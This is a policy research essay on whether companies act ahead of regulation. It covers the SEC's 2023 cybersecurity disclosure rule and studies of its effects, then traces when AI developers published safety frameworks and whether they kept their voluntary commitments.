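| 2011 | SEC guidance | Advice on when existing duties to investors cover cyber risks and incidents |
| 2018 | Further guidance | They should have procedures for disclosing incidents, and insiders must not trade on secret ones |
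| March 2022 | Proposed rule | They could read the likely requirements and object to them |
| July 2023 | Final rule | They knew the exact requirements and dates |
| December 2023 | Rule takes effect | They must report a serious incident within four business days of judging it material, and describe their security management in annual reports for years ending on or after 15 December |

The guidance created no new duty, but it led companies to write more about cyber risk. Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite Gao and colleagues, who found that passages on the subject became longer and more common between 2007 and 2018, with a noticeable rise after 2011. They also cite Li and colleagues, who found that before 2011 few companies mentioned cyber risk, and those that did were more likely to suffer an incident later. Once most companies mentioned it, the link weakened, so investors learned less from any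 one company's mention of it.

If companies prepare for mandates, this rule gave them good reason to start early. The annual report must explain how the company identifies and manages cyber risks, how the board oversees them, and what role and expertise its managers have. A company without a security chief in March 2022 could see that it might soon have to tell investors so. It had 21 months before the rule took effect, and hiring a good security chief can take several months. Listed companies also have securities lawyers who follow SEC proposals, unlike the many small British businesses that had never heard of the GDPR.

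But the rule doesn't require any particular security measure. A company can comply by reporting truthfully that it does very little. It can also draft the text in a few weeks, so it gains nothing by writing it a year early. If companies do act before the rule takes effect, the change should therefore appear in hiring, budgets and board arrangements before it appears in the wording of reports. The Bank Policy Institute, the New York Stock Exchange and SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, opposed the rule and argued that it would lead companies to model their security policies on its headings instead of their own needs.

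Neither of the two main studies isolates hiring, budgets or board expertise between the proposal and the date the rule took effect. Haapamäki and Sihvonen measure text, and the other study's data end in 2018. The other study's measure may be suitable, since it counted security workers in each metropolitan area using 70 million online résumés. With similar data for later years, a researcher could compare security hiring at listed and private companies month by month from 2021. However, on 30 October 2023, between the final rule and its effective date, the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief over their statements about security, so a burst of hiring that November could have been a response to the rule or the lawsuit.

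### What companies wrote

Haapamäki and Sihvonen come closest to using the wording of reports to test whether companies acted early. They sorted sentences about cybersecurity by subject, both in the general risk section that companies already had to include and in the new section that the rule created.

| Subject | Risk section, 2022 | Risk section, 2023 | Risk section, 2024 | New section, 2024 |
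|---|---|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong | 75.8% | 75.7% | 76.1% | 13.3% |
| How the company manages risk | 16.4% | 16.3% | 16.2% | 42.6% |
| Board oversight | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 20.4% |
| Managers' role | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 12.9% |
| Typical number of sentences | 22 | 25 | 26 | 29 |

While the rule was pending, the typical company added three sentences on cybersecurity to the risk section of its annual report but wrote no more about its board or managers than before. After the rule, it kept the old passage and added 29 sentences. Companies therefore did not start reporting their arrangements early, at least in the risk section. They may still have changed those arrangements without reporting it, since a company that hired a security chief in 2022 had little reason to announce it there.

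The study's main sample is 3,440 annual reports filed in 2024, the first year of the new section. The average section had 739 words, and the middle half of companies wrote between 516 and 925. Haapamäki and Sihvonen also measured specificity, the number of names, dates, figures and similar details as a share of all words. It averaged 5%. When an AI model summarised each section, the summary was on average 59% shorter, which they treat as a measure of padding.

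Company size mattered more than industry. Companies worth more than $10 billion wrote about 900 words, and those worth less than $10 million wrote about 500. More profitable and more indebted companies wrote longer and more specific sections. Companies with a board risk committee wrote about 6% more than others and gave more detail. Companies also tended to roughly match their closest competitors in length and detail.

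Companies whose earlier reports contained more legal vocabulary, which the study uses as a sign of litigation risk, wrote shorter and vaguer sections. The rule lets companies leave out technical details that could hinder their response to an attack, so brevity can be a sensible precaution, but it can also protect a company in court. The study can't separate these motives, and all its measures together explain less than a fifth of the variation.

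A past cyber attack made no detectable difference to the length or detail of a company's disclosure, although earlier research had found that breached companies disclosed more when disclosure was voluntary. Haapamäki and Sihvonen suggest that the rule brought every company up to a common minimum. They also report that being a technology firm had no influence, but their regression shows that technology firms wrote about 11% more than others. Those firms were no more specific, so the extra length may have given investors little extra information.

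#### How investors and analysts reacted

To see how investors reacted, Haapamäki and Sihvonen studied 1,204 companies whose annual reports did not coincide with their earnings announcements. They compared share prices and trading over the three days around each filing. Longer, more specific or less padded sections did not go with larger price movements or more trading, including among companies that had suffered an attack and in industries at high risk of one. Annual reports contain much other news, so a small reaction to one section would be hard to detect.

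The study also looked at analysts' questions on earnings calls. Among 345 companies, discussion of cybersecurity rose slightly more at American companies than at foreign ones between 2023 and 2024, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the foreign companies may also have been subject to the SEC's rules, which cover foreign companies that list their shares in the United States. In a third test, investors did not download late-added cybersecurity sections noticeably more than other corrections to annual reports. Only 11 companies had added one late, so the test could have detected only a very large difference.

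Haapamäki and Sihvonen offer a more favourable explanation for the lack of reaction. Investors may get urgent news from incident reports and use the annual section to confirm what they already know. But Haapamäki and Sihvonen can't rule out that investors find the section uninformative. Either way, the rule has not yet given companies a reason to spend more on security to impress the stock market.

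### What it is worth to disclose spending

Before the rule, a company could choose to tell investors about its security spending. Havakhor, Rahman and Zhang (2026), in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital*, examined whether this made it cheaper to raise money. They studied 1,933 American companies outside banking, insurance and real estate from 2006 to 2018. The cost of capital is the average return that a company's shareholders and lenders require:

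cost of capital = E/(E + D) × r_E + D/(E + D) × r_D × (1 − T)

E and D are the market values of the company's shares and debt, r_E and r_D are the returns that shareholders and lenders expect, and T is the tax rate, which matters because companies can deduct interest. If shareholders provide 70% of the money and expect 10%, lenders provide the rest at 5%, and the tax rate is 21%, the cost of capital is about 8.2%.

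Companies that disclosed security investments may differ from others in many ways, so Havakhor and colleagues looked for something outside the managers' control that made disclosure more likely. They used the letters that the SEC sends when it has questions about a listed company's filings, which it reviews at least once every three years. The SEC publishes a letter only after the review ends, so during the review the company has a reason to disclose more while investors don't know that the SEC is asking. The study estimates that disclosing companies paid 7.6% less for capital. This is about 0.6 percentage points off the average cost of 8.5%, or roughly $6 million a year for a company with $1 billion of capital.

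The size of this effect is doubtful. The 7.6% matches an estimated fall of 0.099 standard deviations, with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. But the study also reports that the cost of capital in its sample ranges from 6.5% to 11.8%, and values in that range cannot have a standard deviation above 2.65 points. If the range is correct, the saving is at most about 0.26 points, or 3%. The direction of the effect is better supported. Havakhor and colleagues matched 574 companies that disclosed for the first time with similar companies that never had, and again found a lower cost of capital among the companies that disclosed.

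For the period from 2010, the study also measured investment by counting 14 kinds of security-related software and technology at each company's sites. The cost of capital did not fall significantly for companies that invested more without disclosing it, or for companies that disclosed only the risks they faced. It fell most for companies that both invested heavily and told investors.

This gives a company a reason to invest in security even when no law is expected, as in the scenario where Tarn would have spent the money anyway. Yet 1,119 of the 1,933 companies disclosed no security investment in any year of the study. Havakhor and colleagues list some likely reasons. If a company describes its security and then suffers a breach, customers can argue in court that the measures were inadequate. Investors may also suspect that the company is hiding a problem or wasting money. Managers may not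 have known that lenders and shareholders would reward disclosure.

Investors rewarded voluntary disclosure but ignored the mandatory kind. This may be partly because the two studies measured different reactions over different periods, but there is also a plausible economic explanation. When disclosure is optional, a company that discloses stands out from those that stay silent. Havakhor and colleagues found a larger reduction when a company's description differed from those of its competitors. Once every company must file a similar section, filing one no longer distinguishes a company, and the rule doesn't require companies to report how much they spend. A mandate could therefore weaken one of the motives for early investment while making reports longer. AI companies' safety frameworks call for the same caution, since a company can lengthen the document without spending more.

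### What incident reports revealed

Companies disclosed 60% more incidents after the rule required them to report serious ones, but fewer than 10% of the disclosures described the incident's material impact. IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* gives these figures from the law firm Paul Hastings, which examined 75 disclosures by 48 companies between December 2023 and October 2024. BreachRx, which sells software for handling incidents, found that 48% of disclosures gave specific details of how the company responded.

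Michelle Reed, a lead author of the law firm's report, told IT Brew that companies were reporting incidents partly to avoid SEC claims that they had failed to disclose them. If so, some companies were reporting incidents that the rule did not clearly cover. The number of reports would then reflect how companies tried to comply with the rule, and would be weak evidence about their security.

Fear of how the stock market would react to disclosed incidents seems to have been exaggerated. According to Intelligize, the advisory firm FGS Global counted 43 companies that reported an incident between December 2023 and September 2024. Their shares fell by an average of 0.7% on the first trading day and were down 2.1% after a week, while shares in 16 of the companies rose by more than 0.5%. The clothing company VF Corp. lost almost 8% in a day in December 2023, but it had just told investors that an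 attack was disrupting online orders in the last shopping week before Christmas.

Even a 0.7% loss is $70 million for a company worth $10 billion, which could justify a good deal of security spending if the loss were permanent. Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite a study by Gordon and colleagues in which share prices fell more sharply after breaches that companies reported in this way, then recovered more strongly. That suggests the lasting loss is smaller, and the reason to invest weaker, than the first day's fall implies.

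### Enforcement since the rule

The SolarWinds case was the first in which the SEC sued a computer security executive over a cybersecurity matter, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit*. The company had disclosed in December 2020 that hackers had broken into its systems. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, had told investors only about general, hypothetical risks while they knew of serious problems. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, ruling that the charges "impermissibly rely on hindsight and speculation", The Record reported. The SEC dropped the rest on 20 November 2025. SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) states that the agency did so "in the exercise of its discretion" and cannot bring the same case again.

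The lawsuit was an unusual liability shock for security chiefs because it threatened the person as well as the company. SolarWinds said afterwards that many security chiefs had feared the case would have a chilling effect on their work. A chief who fears a lawsuit may ask for a larger budget or put less in writing. Companies wrote their first annual sections while the case was still open, which may have made those sections vaguer.

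The rule is also under pressure. In January 2025 Reed and the head of BreachRx told IT Brew that a new administration was unlikely to change it. In May 2025 five financial trade associations petitioned the SEC about the rule, according to SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026). In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, invited comments on the agency's wider disclosure requirements. He said he wanted companies to disclose what matters to investors without having to report what doesn't (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026).

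The associations replied by letter in April. According to a summary on the legal site freewritings.law, they asked the SEC to rescind the annual section and the incident reports, or to narrow them and protect companies that make predictions about their security. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reported that in June they still wanted the incident rule rescinded. Lawyers nonetheless expected the SEC to keep examining what companies disclose about cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (2026).

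Expectations can reduce spending as well as increase it. A company that expects the SEC to repeal the rule has less reason to hire permanent staff to comply with it, even while it is in force. Weak compliance spending in 2025 and 2026 might therefore partly reflect the prospect of repeal, so it wouldn't by itself show that disclosure rules don't work.

### What managers say moves their budgets

Before designing their study, Haapamäki and Sihvonen interviewed four experts: the chief research officer of a listed cybersecurity company, a board member of another, the leader of a cybersecurity industry association, and a finance chief who served on an audit committee. The experts thought companies treated the new section as an obligation. They saw its main value as internal, because it formalises who is responsible for security and helps the board oversee it.

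Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity*, a summary of the research, states that the rule has made cyber risks more visible to senior management. This is thin evidence about management's attention, based on interviews with four people. Three of them work in or represent the security industry, which benefits when boards worry about attacks. None of the four was a security manager defending a budget, and the interviews produced no ranking of regulation against breaches, customers, insurers or board pressure.

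Counting board committees would be a firmer test of attention. In 2023, 13% of the companies in the study had a risk committee and 7% had a technology committee. If those percentages had risen faster after March 2022 than before, and faster than at private companies, that would suggest boards had prepared for the rule, though it wouldn't show that they had approved more money.

The British government's GDPR survey, described earlier, is a better guide to what people say about regulation, but the result depends on the question. In that survey, 82% of respondents gave the law at least a little credit for changes in their security, while 23% ranked it first among the reasons.

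Managers can give a misleading answer without being dishonest. Tarn's security manager, for instance, might decide in 2021 that the company needs better protection after a rival loses its records. Because the board is tired of hearing about hackers, she presents the request as preparation for the bill. The board agrees, and in 2025 she tells a researcher that regulation drove the increase in spending. The bill helped her persuade the board, but the rival's breach prompted the request, and the board might have approved the money a year later without the bill.

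If 80 of 100 security managers name regulation as a reason for their latest budget increase, but 60 of those 80 would have received the same money without the law, then the law changed only 20 budgets. A survey can't separate these groups unless it asks what would have happened without the law, and managers can only guess at that. Surveys can also understate the law's effect, since a manager may credit her own foresight for work that the company's lawyers had insisted on.

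Survey results also depend on who answers. A security manager sees the request for money but, unlike the finance chief, not the other projects that the company turned down to pay for it. People who take security seriously are probably more likely to complete a long questionnaire about it, and companies that sell security products benefit from surveys that show rising concern.

Records of what companies did can help check these accounts. Before the SEC's rule, companies disclosed more after a breach of their own. Havakhor and colleagues used breaches at other companies in the same industry as an alternative to the SEC's letters, reasoning that managers would want to reassure investors about a threat in the news. They identified 1,082 incidents at listed companies, and the estimated effect on the cost of capital was similar. They also cite research showing that managers tend to look for solutions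 after a problem appears instead of before. These findings fit the idea that a recent breach influences companies more than a distant rule does. But the studies record what companies disclosed after a breach, and managers may find it easier to reassure investors than to increase the budget.

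## When AI companies made their safety commitments

AI companies' safety commitments are easier to check than a security manager's account of her own budget, because the companies publish them on known dates. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) found twelve developers with a public safety framework and collected and dated the successive versions. Most of the company dates in this table come from that collection or from government announcements. The last column includes bills that failed and requests without legal force, since a company may react to either.

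| Date | What companies did | What governments and legislators did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make safety commitments at the White House | The White House announces a coming executive order and says it will pursue legislation |
| September 2023 | Eight more companies join them (12th). Anthropic publishes the first safety framework (19th) | The UK opens formal talks with frontier AI companies and asks several for their safety policies |
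| October 2023 | Six companies send the UK their safety policies (27th) | President Biden signs an executive order on AI (30th) |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its framework (18th) | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act (9th) |
| February 2024 | | A California senator introduces SB 1047 (7th) |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes a framework (17th). Sixteen companies promise frameworks at a summit in Seoul (21st) | EU governments give the AI Act final approval (21st) |
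| June and July 2024 | Naver (17 June) and Magic (2 July) publish frameworks | |
| 1 August 2024 | | The AI Act enters into force, with most duties still to come |
| 29 September 2024 | | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies sign safety commitments | The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice asks for a safety framework |
| January 2025 | | President Trump revokes Biden's order (20th) |
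| February 2025 | Seven companies publish their first frameworks (3rd to 17th), around the deadline they accepted in Seoul | |
| July 2025 | | The US Senate drops a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (1st). The EU publishes the final Code (10th) |
| 2 August 2025 | | EU duties for general-purpose models take effect |
| 29 September 2025 | | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a separate compliance document (19th). xAI issues a new framework (30th) | Trump signs an order against state AI laws (11th). New York enacts the RAISE Act |
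| 1 January 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |
| 20 March 2026 | | The White House asks Congress to override state AI laws |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a second governance framework | |
| June 2026 | | A US executive order asks companies for early access to their best models |
| 2 August 2026 | | The European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models |

These are the dates when companies made their commitments. A company may have paid for the work behind a framework long before publishing it, or may never have paid for it.

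### What the companies promised

The White House commitments were broad. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to let independent experts do some of the testing of their systems before release, and to invest in protecting unreleased models from theft. They also agreed to develop ways of marking AI-generated content and to report publicly what their systems could and could not do. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), include no deadlines or sums of money, and no definition of when a system would be too dangerous to release. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, made the same promises in September. The White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional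 Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

A safety framework is more specific, because it ties the company's actions to particular dangerous capabilities. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September that year, limiting it to catastrophes in which a model directly causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage (Anthropic, 2023). The company would test its models regularly as they grew. If a model could give real help to someone making biological weapons, Anthropic would not release it or train a stronger one until the company had certain safeguards in place.

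In the same month, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked several companies to set out their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. The request covered nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling", the government's term for the kind of policy Anthropic had published (UK Government, 2023). The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023) lists the six companies that answered on 27 October: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Only Anthropic already had a framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within seven months, while Microsoft, Amazon and Meta took more than 15.

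At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep risks below the intolerable level. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) gives the deadline for the frameworks as the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The signatories also agreed to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risks, and to give the people responsible sufficient resources, though they named no amounts. Four more companies signed later.

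*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes a similar promise that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, made in December 2024. They agreed to assess their models before release. Since August 2023, however, Chinese rules had required a security assessment before the release of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, so part of the promise repeated an existing requirement.

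### What the laws require

Signing the EU's Code of Practice is optional, but Zhang and colleagues explain that companies making the riskiest models must prove they comply with the AI Act some other way if they don't sign. Companies that sign the safety chapter write a framework that defines measurable levels of risk, including at least one their model has not yet reached. They give the framework to the AI Office and must report the most serious incidents within two days.

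California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety protocol and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those that failed to comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on public disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for an ordinary report.

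The federal government has tried to remove such state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on them. According to Zhang and colleagues, Trump's December order could not by itself override state laws, because that generally takes an act of Congress. The White House then asked Congress to act, but its proposal included no federal duty to have a safety framework, as Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A company deciding in late 2025 how much to spend on complying with SB 53 therefore had some reason to doubt that the law would last.

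The June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. It calls this voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

### When the frameworks appeared

Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, 12 have published a framework.

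| When the first framework appeared | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly before any government asked for one | Anthropic | 1 |
| After the UK's request but before the Seoul promise | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 2 |
| Within six weeks of the Seoul promise | Naver, Magic | 2 |
| 3 to 17 February 2025, around the deadline | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere, Nvidia | 7 |
| Never | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |
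| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | 2 |

Even Anthropic may not have acted before it was asked. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says that formal talks with AI companies began in early September, and Donelan asked for policies sometime that month. Anthropic's reply to her, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, says the company adopted its policy "unilaterally".

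The Paris deadline had a clear effect. No company published a first framework between 2 July 2024 and 3 February 2025, and then six did in nine days. Cohere, the last of the six, published on the closing day of the summit, and Nvidia followed six days later. Some of the work was hasty. According to Gallagher, xAI met the deadline with a draft that was mostly placeholders and took another six months to produce a fuller version.

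New legal requirements did not lead any more companies to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in its March edition and the same twelve in December. Zhu's collection, which runs to July 2026, contains no others. Between March 2025 and July 2026, the EU's duties took effect, and California enacted SB 53 and brought it into force.

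Companies that already had a framework did respond to legal deadlines, but only shortly before them. SB 53 gave companies 94 days between enactment and the effective date. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote for the new law, on the 81st day, and xAI issued its new framework on the 92nd. Anthropic revised the compliance document on 24 July 2026, nine days before the European Commission could begin to enforce its rules. This looks similar to companies' late preparation for the GDPR. Writing a framework takes less time than rebuilding a database, though, so a company loses little by finishing its framework in the last two weeks.

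The companies that published nothing faced no penalty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all six and notes that IBM only summarised its existing governance, while Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. When Zhipu signed in Seoul, its chief executive, Peng Zhang, called it imperative to develop robust safety measures. Two years later the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from the company, now called Z.ai.

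Mistral, a French company, signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code but has not published a framework. The Code requires a company to give its framework to the AI Office, so Mistral could have written one that the public hasn't seen. Counting published frameworks may therefore miss some preparation for European law.

### What the companies said about the bills

In the summer of 2024, some of the companies that had promised safety frameworks in Seoul opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made something similar compulsory. In August, OpenAI wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, that the federal government should regulate the risks it addressed instead of the states. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk,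 the founder of xAI, supported it. A company could sincerely believe in safety frameworks and still oppose SB 1047, because the bill also exposed developers to lawsuits and required them to be able to shut models down.

SB 53 left out most of what the companies had disliked. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August 2025, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant with California's rules if it followed the EU's Code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. That would have spared OpenAI a second set of rules while still leaving it with obligations under the Code or the agreement.

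OpenAI's public position on regulation has changed. The Future of Life Institute notes that its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged senators in 2023 to require licences and outside audits. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies which cooperated voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. This is close to the bargain in the economic models of preemption. Later that year, Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

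Meta published a safety framework in February 2025 but declined in July to sign the EU's Code, which has legal weight. It said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole Code. Signing may have been easier for these four, since any provider in Europe has to show somehow that it complies with the Act.

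### Why they acted when they did

The best evidence that a company would have acted without any law comes from Anthropic. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023), the company's chief executive, said that he spent 10% to 20% of his time on the policy for three months and that one of his co-founders spent half. Together, that is about eight or nine weeks of full-time work. If the three months ended when the policy was published, the work began around June 2023, before the White House commitments and the British request. Amodei added that several teams had to hire many more people to have a reasonable chance of meeting the policy's requirements in time. He gave no figures, and he was trying to persuade the governments in the room, but this hiring would count as investment in safety.

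Anthropic nevertheless had reason to expect a law. The EU had been debating its AI Act for two years, and in May 2023 Biden and his vice-president had met the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress the importance of responsible AI. A company that makes a commitment before a particular bill or request can't be responding to it, but may still be preparing for a law it thinks likely.

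Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks before anyone set a deadline, and they have been more willing than other companies to make voluntary commitments in general. The Future of Life Institute records that all three reported on their safety practices under a G7 scheme that began in February 2025, while Meta, xAI and Mistral did not. A lasting difference between companies is easier to explain by their beliefs or the reputation they want than by laws that apply to all of them, though it could also reflect the attention that legislators pay to the best-known developers.

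Government pressure is a better explanation for the seven frameworks of February 2025. The companies had publicly promised ministers they would publish them, and a missing framework would have been noticed at the Paris summit. Before the deadline, Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) organised a conference for experts from the signatories, described in its *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*. No law backed the British government's requests. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the government hosted the first summit but chose not to regulate the development of frontier AI. A new government promised in 2024 to regulate it, but had not yet done so when the paper was written.

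The pressure therefore worked mainly through publicity, as it did when the EPA asked companies to cut 17 toxic chemicals. The commitments were voluntary in that a company could break them without a fine, and several did. But most signatories acted only after a government had asked them to and set a date.

By June 2026, AI companies' safety commitments in the United States were less clearly voluntary. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Commerce Department used export controls that month to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. When the White House asks for early access to a new model, companies now know that the government can stop a release without a new AI law.

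Some companies may have written their February frameworks partly to prepare for European law. The EU's draft Code already called for a framework in December 2024, and Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, noted in January that lawmakers might incorporate the companies' policies into regulation. But the EU's duties were six months away, and the independent experts drafting the Code had not finished it. A company concerned only with European law would have done better to wait for the final text in July. The draft could have influenced what the companies wrote, but the summit is the only good explanation for why they published in those two weeks.

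The companies may have made the Seoul promise to preempt a law, since California was debating SB 1047 at the time. But the seven companies published more than four months after Newsom vetoed the bill, and within four weeks of Trump revoking Biden's order. The threat of American law was then weaker than it had been for more than a year, so they were probably not publishing to prevent legislation.

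A motive to preempt could still explain why the companies promised so little. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. A company that combined the best current practice on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median, so most companies could have promised much more by copying their rivals. Companies that want only to prevent a law, or to keep an awkward promise, should do just enough, which would produce a low median. Inexperience would also produce one, and some of these companies had never written such a document.

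### Laws that drew on the companies' own policies

The companies also supplied much of the content of the laws. At Bletchley Park, Amodei described safety frameworks as a "prototype" for regulation and hoped that governments would turn the best parts of each into rules. The British government had just recommended such frameworks, noting that several companies were already using them. Seven months later, sixteen companies promised to write their own. The EU then included the idea in its Code, and California included it in SB 53.

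METR prints extracts from the company documents beside the matching parts of the Code and SB 53. Anthropic's policy uses "capability thresholds" to decide when the company must strengthen its protections. SB 53 requires each developer to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but lets the developer choose them. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, matched the Code's safety measures with what companies were already doing. Gallagher attributes the resemblance to politics, saying that legislators could pass something only by working with the industry's existing approach.

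This makes it hard to say which caused which. Anthropic's 2023 policy looks like very early preparation for SB 53, enacted in 2025, but legislators partly modeled the law on policies like Anthropic's. The same problem arose with American doctors and caps on damages. A study that compared companies just before and after SB 53 took effect would find little change among those that already had frameworks, since the law mostly required them to have one and follow it. That result wouldn't show that they had prepared for the law. It also wouldn't show that the law had no effect, because it may stop them from abandoning their frameworks later.

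The resemblance also gives some companies a commercial reason to support the law. A developer that already follows a framework spends little to comply, while a rival without one has to create it. Anthropic told the British government that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies, and SB 53 requires the largest ones to do so. Anthropic's support for the law could come from a wish to burden competitors or from a belief that everyone should take these precautions, and the company would say the same thing in either case.

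Anthropic was more cautious once the promise was binding. According to Gallagher, its compliance document is significantly thinner than its voluntary policy and describes levels of risk without committing the company to particular safeguards at each. A company that breaks its SB 53 framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, while breaking the voluntary policy carries none. Lawyers usually advise clients to promise less in a document that a court can enforce. This weakens the idea that the voluntary policy was preparation for compliance, because Anthropic didn't submit that policy when the law arrived. A few weeks after SB 53 took effect, the company also dropped the policy's central commitment to pause.

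Duties that companies had not already taken on, such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities by a fixed deadline, are a clearer test of whether they act early. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but the agreement did not commit them to telling governments. The Future of Life Institute reviewed companies' policies on notifying governments, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI said in its survey response that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. The institute found no commitment from xAI or Mistral. Google DeepMind said that it aimed to share information with governments if a model posed a serious risk that it hadn't reduced. Anthropic had a detailed procedure built around the legal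 deadlines, which it had put in its compliance document.

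## Whether AI companies kept and funded their commitments

A company pays no fine for breaking a voluntary promise, so outsiders have to look for evidence that the company kept it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for this evidence at the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied at that time.

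| When they signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% |

The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Wang and colleagues list Adobe at 36.7%, but their averages for the second group and for all the companies are correct only if Adobe scored 50%.

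The companies that signed first may have scored higher for reasons unrelated to signing first. Six of the seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and those six averaged 74%. Inflection, the seventh, scored 37%, level with the lowest scorers in the second group. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, these companies would have done part of what they promised even without the commitments. The study has no scores for them from before July 2023, which would help to settle this.

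Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none scored full marks. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual company scores it reports are consistent with 17%. The low scores might mean that companies spent little on security, which is expensive. But companies with good security also have reason not to describe it, and the study gave no credit for undisclosed measures.

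Some high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, partly because those that make no images or audio earned the points automatically. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but such reports also help advertise the models.

Only one indicator comes close to measuring funding. It required a company to identify a trust and safety team and show that it gave the team adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection both met it because of the authority they had given their teams. OpenAI, which scored highest overall, did not. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, so a gap of one or two points between companies is weak evidence of a real difference.

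### What the frameworks promise

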